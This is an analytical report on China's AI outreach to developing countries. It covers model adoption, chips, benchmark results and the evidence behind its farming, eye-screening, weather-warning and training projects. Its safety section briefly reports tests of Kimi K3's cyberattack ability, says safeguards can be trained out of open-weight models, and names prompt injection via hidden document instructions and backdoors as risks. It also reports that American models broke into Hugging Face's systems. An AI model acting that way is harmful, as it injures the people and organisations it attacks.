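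Among the general public, by contrast, American services received an estimated 93 percent of chatbot website visits in August 2025, according to Wang and Siler-Evans (2026) in *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets*, a study for the American research organisation RAND. The study used estimates of visits to seven American and thirteen Chinese chatbot websites from 135 countries. Visits to the Chinese sites had risen by 460 percent in two months around the launch of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025. As the economics blog Conversable Economist (2026) points out, web traffic data omit organisations that download a model and run it themselves, which is the kind of use the white paper's third stage is about.

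Microsoft estimated DeepSeek's market share at 89 percent in China, 56 percent in Belarus, 49 percent in Cuba and 43 percent in Russia, and judged that Africans used it two to four times as much as people in other regions. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026) attributes the African figure partly to promotion and to partnerships with firms such as Huawei. ClickOrlando (2026) adds that DeepSeek often did well where it was the default chatbot on Chinese phones. Microsoft is not a neutral observer because it sells competing products, but it has no obvious reason to exaggerate a rival's success. DeepSeek has few users in Belarus and Cuba despite its large shares, because few people there use AI, and those who do have limited alternatives because American services are restricted.

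South Korea is a better test of what developers choose when they have alternatives. Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases*, reports a Korean think tank's study of 1,845 models that Korean accounts published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026. Developers had built 49.3 percent of them on Chinese models, 35.9 percent on American ones and 14.9 percent on Korean ones. The Chinese share was 1.2 percent in 2023. Ma writes for the Global Times, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper with an interest in the result, but the figures come from Korean newspapers.

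Chinese models are probably the most popular among developers who build on open weights, but most chatbot users outside China still use American chatbots. The figures on chatbot use are from 2025 and may be out of date, since the field changes quickly.

### Chips and their software

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has changed the limits several times since. It also restricts sales of the machines used to make such chips, which slows Chinese manufacturers' efforts to make their own chips. As a result, Chinese companies cannot get as much computing power as they want, even as China offers it to other countries.

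Chen and Gu are more confident, writing in the Global Times that China has "firmly kept the initiative" through its own innovation in chips. 张 and 程 report that Zheng Weimin, the Tsinghua professor who gave the keynote at the conference where the white paper came out, said Chinese chips are becoming more numerous and more powerful but lack software. The purchase price is only part of what a chip costs to use, because engineers also have to adapt and tune programs to run well on it.

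The reason is largely historical. Most AI software relies on CUDA, a set of programming tools that Nvidia has developed since the 2000s and that works only on its own chips. Chinese chipmakers' tools differ from CUDA and from one another. Buyers who save money on Chinese chips may therefore spend it on engineers to adapt their software, and a health ministry in West Africa would have more trouble hiring those engineers than a company in Shenzhen would. Zheng had a reason to stress the problem, since his consortium is building a common software layer to solve it, but he was speaking to Chinese chip companies and is unlikely to have invented it.

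Hugging Face's autumn report supports his claim about Nvidia's position. About half of the leading models on the site don't list the hardware used to train them. Models trained on Nvidia chips make up 41.6 percent of all the leading models, or about four-fifths of those with known hardware. That share was slightly higher than in June.

Chinese chips have better prospects for running models than for training them, because running a model is less demanding. Hugging Face observes that Chinese developers now release open models with explicit support for domestic chips, and that Alibaba has invested in chips designed for running models. Qujing Technology, a company at the October conference, divides the work of answering a question among different types of chip, giving each the part it handles best. If these efforts succeed, Chinese suppliers could sell a foreign government a model and the chips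 to run it as one package. This would shift some of the government's dependence from Nvidia to its Chinese supplier.

American analysts disagree about how Washington should respond. *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Daniels and Dohmen, 2026), another RAND study, recommends combining a "recalibration" of export controls with more support for American open models and incentives for companies to license them generously. Daniels and Dohmen reason that China hopes to gain influence by spreading its technology, and that countries can choose an American open model only if a good one exists.

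### How good are the models?

Estimates of how far Chinese models lag differ by several months. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the best models. Hugging Face's autumn report, which covers newer models and uses a different index, puts the leading open models two to five months behind closed ones. Both organizations have a stake in the result, since CAISI belongs to a government that wants to stay ahead and Hugging Face's business depends on open models. But the newer models alone could explain much of the difference.

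People who compare answers without knowing which model wrote them have sometimes preferred the Chinese model's answer. On Arena, a website that ranks models by these preferences, Kimi K3 ranked above Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in building the visible parts of websites, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). It tied with Sol in general text.

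Average scores hide how much the gap between Chinese models and the best models varies by subject. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, each solved 69 percent of the tasks, compared with 70 percent for Fable 5 and 74 percent for the best model. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 63 percent, while most open models scored below 10 percent. A Chinese model would therefore serve a government almost as well as the best model for programming, but could be much worse for supporting its research institutes.

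Zhipu's models cost less to use than Fable 5, but the difference is smaller than list prices suggest. 凤凰网 reports that GLM-5.2 costs $4.40 per million output tokens and Fable 5 costs $50, more than eleven times as much. On DeepSWE, an average task cost $3.99 with the newer GLM-5.3 and $13.41 with Fable 5, a little over three times as much. Models use different numbers of tokens to finish a task, so a lower price per token does not always reduce the cost of a task by the same proportion.

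### Are they safe to use?

In July 2026, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute tested whether Kimi K3 could carry out cyberattacks. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs code inside Google's Chrome browser, the model never took full control of its target. The strongest American models did so in 20 cases on average. The testers also had Kimi K3 try to break into a simulated company network, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models finished in six and seven. The network had no defenders, so real attacks would be harder.

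The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is more critical of the model's safeguards, which did not stop it from attempting any of this. The American models could attack as well as they did only because they were tested with their safeguards off, and the public versions have them on. A determined user can usually train safeguards out of an open-weight model, so Moonshot could not have completely solved the problem by adding better ones. The danger is mainly to people whom a user of the model might attack, and a health ministry can infer little from it about whether the model is safe on the ministry's own network.

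For that, the ministry would need to know whether outsiders could turn the model against it, for instance by hiding instructions in a document the model reads. An article in Just Security, an American law and policy journal, proposes holding American and foreign models to common standards on such weaknesses, hidden "backdoors" and ideological bias. It predicts that no Chinese model would come close to passing. That prediction is hard to check until the standards exist, but such standards would help foreign buyers, who have few ways to compare models on security.

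Defenders of Chinese open models reply that the alternatives carry risks too. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, offers an example from his own company. *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026) reports that American models broke into Hugging Face's systems and that the company used a Chinese model to investigate. Investigators can run an open model on their own machines without sending evidence to another firm, and a model that will discuss attacks can help them understand one. Running a model locally also addresses part of the worry about data. Australia, Germany and the United States have tried to limit the use of DeepSeek, but a government that runs the weights on its own servers does not have to send DeepSeek any data.

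Moving a Chinese model to other servers does not remove all of its political censorship, because some of it is trained into the weights. Chinese rules require companies that offer chatbots to the public in China to keep their output in line with "core socialist values", and developers train their models accordingly. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a Moonshot model from late 2025, it found the model's answers in Chinese heavily censored, about as much as those of the most censored model from China it had tested. The model was relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic.

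Users can remove some of this by training the model further. The American search company Perplexity did so with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025 and published the result. Further training takes money and skill, and a ministry has to notice the bias first. CAISI's results suggest that censorship can vary widely between languages, so a government that plans to use a Chinese model in Hausa or Khmer cannot rely on tests in English. It would have to write its own questions, including some about China.

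## Do the farming, health and weather projects work?

The farm project in Brazil almost certainly saves farmers time and effort, but most of the benefit seems to come from ordinary small machines rather than AI. The published figures for costs, yields and incomes lack the details an outsider would need to check them. The eye-screening project in Africa relies on a promising medical idea that researchers in several countries are still testing. The white paper's figures for MAZU, a Chinese weather-warning system, count the countries that use it but don't measure whether it protects anyone.

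### Small farms in Brazil

A Science and Technology Backyard is a base in a farming area where university staff and graduate students live and help farmers try new methods. China Agricultural University set up the first one in Hebei province in 2009. The Brazilian version began in September 2021, according to *Chinese Machinery Empowers Family Farming in Brazil* (Gong, 2026). A non-profit association and Brazilian representatives asked Yang Minli, a professor at the university, for help with small farms. The request surprised Yang, who thought of Brazilian agriculture as a model for China. Brazil's large estates fit that view, but its small farmers cannot afford the big imported machines, and Brazilian factories do not make suitable small ones.

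The first backyard opened on 13 November 2024 in Apodi, a municipality in north-east Brazil, and the second opened in Brasilia less than a month later. China Agricultural University set up both in partnership with the University of Brasilia and Sinomach Digital Technology, part of a Chinese state-owned machinery group. Fifteen Chinese companies provided 62 small and medium-sized machines and more than 60 sets of data equipment. Brasil de Fato reports that the Banco do Brasil Foundation sponsored the forum at which China's education minister launched the Brasilia centre.

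The companies also hope to sell machines. According to Xinhua Silk Road's *"Smart Courtyards" Breathe New Life into Brazilian Family Farms* (2026), several Chinese and Brazilian machinery makers signed agreements of intent in 2025 to build assembly plants together.

In Brasilia, sensors in the fields measure temperature and humidity and check leaves for pests, while the farm machines test the soil as they work. The readings go through BeiDou satellite base stations to a program on the farm manager's phone or computer. Models of crop growth, pests and local weather then produce a planting plan for each farm. Xinhua Silk Road describes how Sérgio Sauer, the professor who leads the project on the Brazilian side, saw on a screen that one plot was getting dry. He marked it with a mouse and set the watering time to 25 minutes, and valves several kilometres away opened. The planting models may well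 use AI, but the watering is remote control, because Sauer decided how to respond to the sensor reading.

The examples from Apodi involve even less AI. Edmilson Xavier da Costa Filho grows five hectares of rice there with his family of three. Preparing the land used to take them about four days with animals and hand tools, and now takes a morning with a crawler tractor and a digitally controlled tiller. Another farmer, who lost an arm in an accident, harvests with a machine the team adapted for him. Both men would probably have gained nearly as much from machines with no connection to a computer.

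### What the Brazilian figures mean

According to the Science and Technology Daily, the white paper credits the Brasilia project with cutting material and labour costs by 8 to 12 percent and raising corn and sugarcane yields by 6 to 10 percent. For Apodi, it reports an 80 percent rise in production efficiency and a 60 to 80 percent rise in farmers' incomes.

The Brasilia figures are older than the white paper. They appeared in Xinhua Silk Road's article in July 2026 and again two weeks later in the Science and Technology Daily, where Wang (2026), in *Sci-tech Backyard Makes Brazilian Agriculture Smarter*, also opens with Sauer and the 25 minutes of watering. The Apodi figures are in neither article. Gong's report from May and Forum Macao's *Use of Chinese Machinery Increases Farmers' Income in Northeast Brazil* (2026), from April, give other numbers. (Forum Macao is a body for trade between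 China and Portuguese-speaking countries.)

| Account | Costs and yields | Efficiency or productivity | Incomes | Families reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum Macao, April 2026 | – | Up to seven times higher for lettuce and coriander | Growth, with no figure | Nearly 2,000 |
| Gong, May 2026 | Corn yields "expected" to rise 40% | – | Up 80–90% for growers of lettuce and coriander | Over 1,000 |
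| Xinhua Silk Road, July 2026 | Costs down 8–12%, yields up 6–10% | Up nearly 200% for large-scale corn | – | – |
| Wang, August 2026 | Costs down 8–12%, yields up 6–10% | Nearly doubled for large-scale corn | – | – |
| White paper, as reported, October 2026 | Costs down 8–12%, yields up 6–10% (Brasilia) | Up 80% (Apodi) | Up 60–80% (Apodi) | – |

Some of the differences arise because the accounts cover different crops and places, but others look like mistakes. A rise of nearly 200 percent would almost triple the efficiency of corn farming, not double it, and Xinhua Silk Road wrote only that the technology "could" have this effect.

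"Efficiency" is also too vague to check. Da Costa's family now prepares its land about eight times as fast, a gain of roughly 700 percent in the efficiency of that one job, but the field may produce no more rice. A sevenfold gain in productivity for lettuce growers whose incomes have not doubled makes sense if the figure refers to a single task.

To judge the white paper's figures, a reader would need to know three things that the press accounts leave out.

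- **The baseline.** The team may have compared each farm with its own results in an earlier year, or with neighbouring farms that did not take part. The choice matters because rainfall alone can easily change a corn yield by more than 10 percent from one year to the next.
- **The sample.** Farmers who volunteer for a new project are often more skilled or more ambitious than their neighbours and might have improved anyway. The Brasilia site is also unusual. Xinhua Silk Road calls it a family farm, but Wang describes it as a 500-hectare experimental farm run by a university, a hundred times the size of da Costa's plot. If the Brasilia figures come from there, they are a poor guide to what a family would gain.
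- **The period.** The backyards opened at the end of 2024 and the figures were in print by July 2026, so they can cover two growing seasons at most.

A trial planned in Brazil could provide better evidence than any figure in the table, if the results are published. Democracia Socialista's *Mecanizar a agricultura familiar e produzir alimentos saudáveis*, an article from a current within the governing Workers' Party, describes a plan to test the donated machines in Apodi for a year and assess how well they worked, how much they increased output and how they changed families' lives. The partners included a federal technical institute and the state's research foundation, which have less reason than the manufacturers to exaggerate.

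### Why an income percentage needs a starting margin

The same change on a farm can cut costs by 8 to 12 percent and raise income by 60 to 80 percent. The example below uses invented farms, not data from Brazil. Each farm starts with revenue of 100 and then improves by the percentages reported for Brasilia, while prices stay the same.

| | Farm A before | Farm A after | Farm B before | Farm B after |
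|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 106 to 110 | 100 | 106 to 110 |
| Materials and labour | 60 | 55.2 to 52.8 | 40 | 36.8 to 35.2 |
| Other costs | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Surplus | 20 | 30.8 to 37.2 | 40 | 49.2 to 54.8 |
| Rise in surplus | | 54 to 86% | | 23 to 37% |

The percentage rise in Farm A's surplus is more than twice Farm B's because Farm A started with a smaller surplus. The technology did the same for both farms, and Farm B is still much better off. A percentage rise in income therefore means little without the starting surplus. The white paper's figure for Apodi is quite believable for poor farmers, but it would not show that the technology worked better in Apodi than in Brasilia.

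The example also leaves out things that would matter to a real family. It counts no cost for the machines because the companies gave them away. If Farm A had to spend 11 a year on loan payments, fuel and repairs, the smaller of its two possible gains would disappear. A 10 percent fall in the price of corn would have almost the same effect. A family that does its own work pays no wages, so saving three days of labour raises its cash income only if someone uses those days to earn money.

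### Machines or AI?

The strongest independent evidence on the machines comes from Maranhão, another state in the north-east. *Turning the Key*, by the Brazilian news site O Joio e O Trigo, reports on visits in May 2025 to settlements of the Landless Workers' Movement, which campaigns for land reform. The movement was testing small Chinese rice harvesters under a related agreement. Railson Sousa Lima, a rice farmer, estimated that two of them did 24 days' work in two or three days. The harvesters cost about $4,000 each, while the closest alternative sold in Brazil costs 550,000 reais (roughly $100,000).

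The people in the article are not neutral, because the movement helped arrange the cooperation and wants to build such machines itself. But the reporters watched the harvesters at work, and a farmer is unlikely to be wrong about whether a harvest took three days or a month. The effect is so large because few family farms have machinery, and almost any working machine saves a great deal of labour where people harvest by hand. The article reports that in the 2017 farm census, only 12 percent of Brazil's family farms had a tractor, and in the north-east the share was 1.3 percent.

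Nothing in the article suggests that the harvesters use AI. AI also doesn't seem to explain the gains Gong describes. For example, a vegetable grower named Alcione found a walking tractor so useful that she planned to borrow money for one. The data platform might still save water and pesticide, or warn a farmer of a disease in time. To measure its benefit, the backyards would have to compare farms that have both the machines and the platform with similar farms that have only the machines.

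Such a study is feasible. Forum Macao's *Brazil and China expand co-operation in agricultural innovation to strengthen family farming* (2026) reports that Brazil's science ministry and the Chinese embassy held a seminar in Brasilia in January 2026, where a new joint laboratory on mechanisation and AI was presented. Without such a comparison, the Brazilian case is good evidence that small tractors work but only weak evidence that AI does.

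### Eye scans for pregnant women in Africa

Airdoc, a Beijing company listed in Hong Kong, makes cameras that photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It also makes software that checks the pictures for signs of disease. The retina is the easiest place in the body to see small blood vessels without surgery. Diabetes and high blood pressure damage small vessels in many organs, so a picture of the retina can reveal an illness that began elsewhere.

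In pregnancy, the main target is pre-eclampsia, a condition with high blood pressure that usually appears after the twentieth week and can harm the kidneys, liver and brain. It is one of the main causes of death among pregnant women. It often starts months before any symptoms, when the vessels that supply the placenta fail to develop properly. Airdoc's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2026* (2026) describes the company's method as based on a link between the small vessels of the retina and those of the placenta.

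Doctors have long known that severe pre-eclampsia can narrow the retina's arteries, cause bleeding or even detach the retina. But by that stage, doctors can usually detect the condition from high blood pressure. Airdoc is trying to identify women at high risk early, when a doctor might see nothing wrong with their eyes, which is much harder. It has also applied for a patent on detecting gestational diabetes, which begins in pregnancy and makes pre-eclampsia more likely.

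According to the Science and Technology Daily, Airdoc developed its system for Africa with the Gates Foundation, a global health research institute and local medical institutions. They made the camera cheaper and adapted the software to work offline. They have completed a pilot in Niger, and "preliminary verification" is under way in Ghana, South Africa and Tanzania. The newspaper also mentions algorithms adapted to "African facial features". This is puzzling because the software examines the inside of the eye, where differences in pigment matter more than the shape of the face. The phrase may be a loose translation or refer to how an automatic camera finds the eye.

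The Gates Foundation's role is not entirely clear. Airdoc writes that it "participated in projects related to" the foundation, which could mean that it received a grant or worked for an institution that did. The foundation's *The International Peace Maternity Child Health Hospital of The China Welfare Institute* (2025) records a $2.2 million grant to a Shanghai hospital for tools that predict risks in pregnancy, for use in Africa, and does not mention Airdoc. A search found no similar record in Airdoc's name, but partners in a larger project often do not have one.

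### What a trial should report

Airdoc told investors in August 2026 that it had completed the "clinical validation" of its pre-eclampsia algorithm on samples from several countries. The passages announcing this don't give the number of women or the accuracy of the predictions. Elsewhere in the same document, the company more cautiously describes the technology as a foundation for studies that are still "subject to full validation". The white paper refers to preliminary verification in three countries, which also suggests that the work is unfinished. Airdoc may have tested the algorithm on stored images but not yet on enough women in African clinics.

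Any report of such a test needs to give both its sensitivity and its specificity. Sensitivity is the percentage of women who later develop pre-eclampsia that the scan flags. Specificity is the percentage of women who stay healthy that it does not flag. A company can make either number look excellent by itself. For example, a scan that flags every woman has perfect sensitivity.

Suppose a clinic scans 1,000 pregnant women, of whom 50 will develop pre-eclampsia. With a sensitivity of 80 percent, the scan flags 40 of them and misses 10. With a specificity of 90 percent, it also flags 95 of the 950 healthy women. The clinic must then follow 135 women closely, though only 30 percent of them will develop the condition. If specificity drops to 80 percent, false alarms double to 190 and that share falls to 17 percent. A rural clinic in Niger with one midwife might not be able to handle the extra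 visits, although a hospital in Beijing could.

The trial should also report how many weeks pregnant the women were, because low-dose aspirin, the main preventive treatment, works best when it starts early. It should count the photographs that were too blurred to use, and compare the scan with what a midwife can already do by measuring blood pressure and asking about earlier pregnancies. If the scan adds little to a blood pressure cuff, which costs a few dollars, Niger would do better to buy more cuffs.

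Airdoc's record in China resolves few of these questions. Its software has carried out more than 37 million tests, and in 2020 its product for detecting diabetic damage to the retina received the country's first top-class medical device certificate for eye-scanning AI. A specialist can check that product's results immediately because the damage is visible in the photograph, whereas nobody can check a pre-eclampsia result until months later.

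Airdoc also reports that one community clinic in Beijing scanned over 12,000 people and "accurately" referred about 1,700 of them to larger hospitals. That figure measures how often the software flagged someone, but judging its accuracy would require knowing how many of those patients turned out to be ill.

### What other researchers have found

Airdoc's idea has support elsewhere. Grand Challenges' *Visionary AI* describes a project led by Liat Shenhav of New York University. Shenhav's earlier work on 1,400 pregnant women in the United States "showed promise" in predicting pre-eclampsia from retinal vessels in the first three months of pregnancy. The team plans to recruit and scan another 2,000 women at research centres in two Indian cities. This is a good model for a study in Niger because the researchers choose the women before anyone knows who will fall ill.

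The Gates Foundation is also paying an Indian competitor, Remidio, to study the same question. It granted the company $1.3 million over 17 months to predict pre-eclampsia and gestational diabetes with a retinal camera in Africa and Asia (Gates Foundation, *Remidio Innovative Solutions Pvt. Ltd*, 2026). The grant is meant to test whether retinal imaging can help detect complications at all, according to ThePrint's *Remidio receives Gates Foundation grant to develop retinal imaging-based maternal health screening* (2026). The foundation would have less reason to pay for this if it already had convincing results from Airdoc.

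In May 2026, the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine announced a research programme with Ugandan partners on detecting several diseases by examining the eye. The International Centre for Eye Health's *African Oculomics Research Programme to unlock early detection of disease* (2026) describes the programme as exploratory, which is also a fair description of the field.

Even after an accurate scan, a woman who learns that she is at risk still has to reach a clinic that can treat her. CU Anschutz's *Artificial intelligence could boost eye care in low-income countries* (2025) describes research in Rwanda which found that AI screening with immediate results could increase the number of patients with diabetic eye disease who went on to get care. Airdoc's offline software might offer the same advantage, since a woman could hear her result before she leaves. The most useful figure for the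 Niger pilot would be how many of the flagged women received treatment.

Money for independent tests is available. In February 2026, the Gates Foundation, the Novo Nordisk Foundation and Wellcome committed $60 million for researchers in poorer countries to lead evaluations of AI health tools (Gates Foundation, *Philanthropic Partnership Backs Country-Led Research to Guide the Use of AI*, 2026). The first round of funding is for mature tools that help primary and community health workers make decisions. Airdoc's pregnancy scan may not be mature enough to qualify.

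### Weather warnings from MAZU

China's national weather service, the China Meteorological Administration, runs MAZU, a system that uses AI to help other countries' weather services spot dangerous weather and issue warnings. It is named after a Chinese sea goddess who protects sailors. Conventional forecasting programs calculate the physics of the atmosphere on supercomputers, which most poor countries cannot afford. An AI model trained on decades of past weather can produce a forecast in minutes on a few chips.

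A weather service can use MAZU through the cloud, which needs little more than an internet connection, or have a localised version that engineers adapt to the country's conditions. Adapting it would mean adding data from local weather stations, maps of rivers and hills, and the levels of rain or wind at which officials issue a warning. The white paper reportedly counts seven countries with localised versions and more than 40 that use the cloud.

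Some of the money appears to come from Chinese foreign aid. In June 2026, Zhao Fengtao, a deputy head of China's aid agency, mentioned a new public cloud version of MAZU alongside a special "Digital South" fund, according to the National Business Daily. Zhao described both as uses of technology to reduce poverty but did not say how much of the fund, if any, goes to MAZU.

People's Daily Online reports that Xi Jinping promised in July to bring MAZU into use in 30 countries. It is hard to tell whether China has kept the promise, because "use" (落地应用) could mean either cloud access or a localised version. China had already passed the target by October if cloud access counts, but was 23 countries short if only localised versions do. Localising the system for a country takes far more work than opening an account, so the first thing to check in any future announcement is which type of access it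 refers to.

The white paper reportedly calls MAZU the world's first national-level public AI weather product to respond to Early Warnings for All. That 2022 United Nations initiative aims to protect everyone on Earth with early warnings by the end of 2027. Being first in such a narrow category is weak evidence of how good the system is.

### From a forecast to a saved life

A forecast is only the first step in warning people. Suppose MAZU predicts 150 millimetres of rain in a day over a river valley. Someone has to work out which villages the river will flood, and an authorised official has to issue a warning in time. The warning then has to reach people at night, in their own language, by phone, radio or loudspeaker. They have to believe it, and they need a safe place to go and a way to get there.

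Weakness at any step from forecast to response limits how many people a warning system protects. Suppose forecasters catch 80 percent of dangerous floods, officials issue a timely warning for 70 percent of those, the warning reaches 60 percent of the people at risk, and half of them act on it. Only 17 percent of people at risk get to safety because of a warning (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5). If a better model raises the share of floods caught to 90 percent, the result rises to 19 percent. If the country instead spends the money on sirens and mobile alerts and reaches 90 percent of people, the result is 25 percent. A country with poor forecasts and a good siren network would gain more from the better model, so MAZU's value depends on what each country already has.

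Whether a storm forecast saves lives depends partly on local infrastructure and preparation. Libya's weather service warned of Storm Daniel about three days before it struck in September 2023, but two old dams above the city of Derna burst and thousands of people died. In Bangladesh, a cyclone killed at least 300,000 people in 1970, while recent storms of similar strength have killed far fewer. Forecasts helped, but Bangladesh also built thousands of shelters and trained tens of thousands of volunteers to carry warnings from door to door.

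The counts of seven and 40 countries don't show whether the projects work. The 40 could include both countries whose forecasters rely on MAZU every day and countries where only one forecaster has a login. State broadcaster CCTV reported that a forum in Shanghai in July 2026 would present the results of MAZU's first year, so the weather administration may have more informative data than the white paper reports.

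The forecasts are the easiest part to test. For each country, the administration could publish how many dangerous events MAZU predicted, how many it missed, how often it raised a false alarm and how many hours of notice it gave. Comparing these numbers with those for the country's previous system would show whether MAZU is an improvement. False alarms matter as much as misses, because people who have repeatedly evacuated for nothing may ignore the next warning.

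Proving that MAZU saves lives would take longer. Researchers could interview households after a flood to learn who received a warning, when, and what they did. They could also compare deaths in places that already have the system with deaths in similar places still waiting for it. China's plan to add countries gradually makes this comparison possible if someone collects the data from the beginning. A single year with few deaths would prove little, since the country may have had no severe storms. Even a real fall in deaths might be due to new shelters or better roads.

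### Why success stories are weak evidence

Whoever chose the white paper's cases had every reason to pick ones that went well. The Science and Technology Daily calls them "typical cases", which in English suggests average ones. The usual Chinese expression, 典型案例, means cases that serve as a model, so a Chinese reader would expect the best ones.

The Brazilian project had already appeared in an official collection of this type. Xinhua Silk Road's article about it belongs to a series called *AI from China Benefits the World*, which is also the title of a yearly book of cooperation stories. The China Economic Information Service, a Xinhua company, produces the book under the guidance of the NDRC, according to Xinhua Silk Road's *Case collection released in Shanghai highlights AI-based global cooperation for mutual benefit* (2026). The third edition is the collection that came out with the NDRC's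 action plan in July 2026, as Xinhua reported. The head of the NDRC unveiled the 2025 edition, which "showcases China's contributions", according to the Belt and Road Portal's *AI-themed case collection unveiled, highlighting global achievements in AI cooperation* (2025).

The same figure of 8 to 12 percent for Brasilia appears in a Xinhua article, a newspaper and the white paper, but the numbers probably all come from one team, so these are not three independent confirmations. An institution under the NDRC also helped compile the white paper, so the case could easily have passed to it from the earlier collection.

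Showing only the best results can make projects look effective even when none of them work. Suppose, for example, that Chinese institutions run 200 farm projects abroad and none has any real effect, but luck and weather typically move yields up or down by about 10 percent. If an editor picks the ten projects with the best results, their yields will be up by about 20 percent on average. Readers would get a false idea of what the technology does, even though every figure in the book was true. China's projects surely do better than that, but readers cannot tell how much better from the most successful ones alone.

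A fuller record would include failures as well as successes, as the reporting from Maranhão does. A rice variety called BRS 502 gave very good yields at one settlement, Diamante Negro Jutaí. At another, Cristina Alves, only about 20 percent of the seed germinated and the rains came a month late, so the new harvesters had no rice to harvest. A government deciding whether to buy the machines would learn more from the second settlement, because it shows that harvesters are of little use without suitable seed and favorable weather.

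Like China, companies and donors everywhere prefer to publicise successes, and they often measure them by reach. Slashdot's *Retina Scan for Diabetes Could Also Reduce Deaths During Pregnancy* summarises a blog post in which Bill Gates recommends Remidio's camera by noting its use on more than 15 million patients in 40 countries. MAZU's count of countries is the same sort of evidence. To remedy this, China, companies and donors would all have to publish a list of every project at the start, with the result they hope for, and later report what happened to each one, including those that stopped.

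## What training does China offer developing countries?

Most of the training consists of courses in China for officials, researchers and teachers, often lasting only a week or two. The white paper's main example is a more ambitious program that brings African university lecturers to Beijing so that they can teach their own students when they return. Some have begun teaching. Few people have taken part so far, and those who attend the shortest courses probably learn more about China's AI industry than about how to build or run an AI system.

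### Lecturers from ten African countries

The programme's English name is the AI Compute Faculty Development Initiative. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit research institute, runs it with Peking University and the African Scientific, Research and Innovation Council (ASRIC), an African Union body. According to the Science and Technology Daily, the white paper reports that the programme covers university teachers from 10 countries and has a long-term plan to reach 52, which would be nearly every country in Africa.

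The first group of lecturers came in April 2026. The fullest account of their studies is by Wang (2026), in *Can China-Africa AI cooperation turn access into local capability?*, an article from the state-run China Economic Net. They had three main subjects:

- processor architecture, or how the design of a chip affects the calculations it does well
- compiler optimisation, which means improving the software that translates a program into instructions for a particular chip
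- distributed training, which means splitting the work of training one model among many chips

These subjects cover the computing systems that AI runs on. They suit a university with a few old computers, because a lecturer who knows these subjects can get more out of the equipment. They would be less useful to someone who wants to teach students to build a program that recognises crop diseases.

For practical work, the lecturers used FlagOS, BAAI's open-source software for running AI on different kinds of chips. A lecturer can use it with whatever chips the university has. China could also benefit, because engineers who learned on FlagOS would find it easier to switch from Nvidia's chips to Chinese ones.

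The programme includes some access to computing power. Lin Yonghua, BAAI's chief engineer, told a conference in Shanghai in July that the aim was to pool idle or little-used hardware and make it available to universities in developing countries. Wang does not report how much of the hardware each university can use or for how long, which a lecturer would need to know before promising students a course with practical exercises.

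Neither Wang nor the Science and Technology Daily gives the length of the Beijing course or the number of lecturers in the first group. The second group was to have 15, with applications due by 25 June 2026, according to Science Africa's *call for application in artificial intelligence capacity development*. If the first group was about the same size, the two together would come to around 30 people. It is unclear whether the second course has taken place. The white paper's figure of 10 countries matches the first group alone, so the compilers may have written that passage before the second group arrived. (Khaled Ghedira, ASRIC's vice-chair, put the number at 11 countries in July, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Multiple Major Achievements Released for the First Time!* (2026).)

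Each group has 15 lecturers, so the organisers would need at least three more groups after the first to reach 52 countries, even if every lecturer came from a new country. Many countries would then have only one trained lecturer, so the number of countries reached is a poor measure of how much teaching the programme leads to.

The white paper reportedly adds that the programme was an outstanding case of the 2026 AI for Good initiative. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, runs a programme called AI for Good. The contents list of the ITU's *AI for Good Innovate for Impact Interim Report 2026* (2026) includes FlagOS among its 266 projects, but no project title mentions the training. The white paper may be referring to the FlagOS entry or to a different list. A place among 266 projects would be weak evidence that the training works.

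### Why train teachers?

*AI Compute Faculty Development Initiative*, a notice from the Ghanaian university KNUST, describes the lecturers as "seed teachers" who are to set up practical AI courses at their own institutions. In *WAIC 2026 Insights丨Khaled GHEDIRA* (2026), published by the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, Ghedira calls this approach "a powerful multiplier" because a modest investment in one group of instructors can eventually reach far more people.

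If 15 lecturers go home and each teaches 40 students a year for five years, they would reach 3,000 students (15 × 40 × 5), whereas a course for 15 engineers would reach 15. But if only five of the lecturers get a course onto the timetable, the total falls to 1,000. If all 15 teach but lose their access to computing power after the first year, it falls to 600. Some lecturers may also leave for better-paid jobs in industry or abroad, and those who know the subject best are the most likely to get such offers.

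Some evidence suggests that the lecturers have begun passing on their training. In May 2026, Kedir Yassin Hussen, one of the first group, spent six days teaching colleagues and students at the University of Gondar in Ethiopia, drawing on the Beijing curriculum and using computing power from FlagOS. That is far short of a university course that runs every year. Wang's source is the FlagOS project, which has an interest in the programme's success but would have little reason to invent such a modest event. Ghedira also said in July that some of the other lecturers had begun teaching.

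Fitsum Assamnew Andargie, who leads an AI laboratory at Addis Ababa University, said students had worked on laptops and Google Colab, an online computing service, before the laboratory opened its own servers to them. Demand then rose so quickly that the laboratory needed staff and rules to share out computing time. Fitsum also said that researchers spent more time on experiments than on turning the results into services for other people. A course on chips and compilers would help more with the demand for computing time than with turning research into services.

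Other Chinese institutions are training teachers. UNESCO-ICHEI, a UNESCO centre in Shenzhen, worked with an association of East African universities to train 18 core lecturers, starting with two online sessions in spring 2025. In August 2026, 50 Uzbek schoolteachers completed a course at the Guangzhou campus of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, and HKUST(GZ) (2026) expects a second group. In September, more than 80 education officials, teachers and teacher trainers from 13 African countries came to Shanghai for a course on AI and science teaching (Jiang, 2026, *2026年“中非STEM教育教师培训合作计划”研修班开幕*).

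### Promises and results

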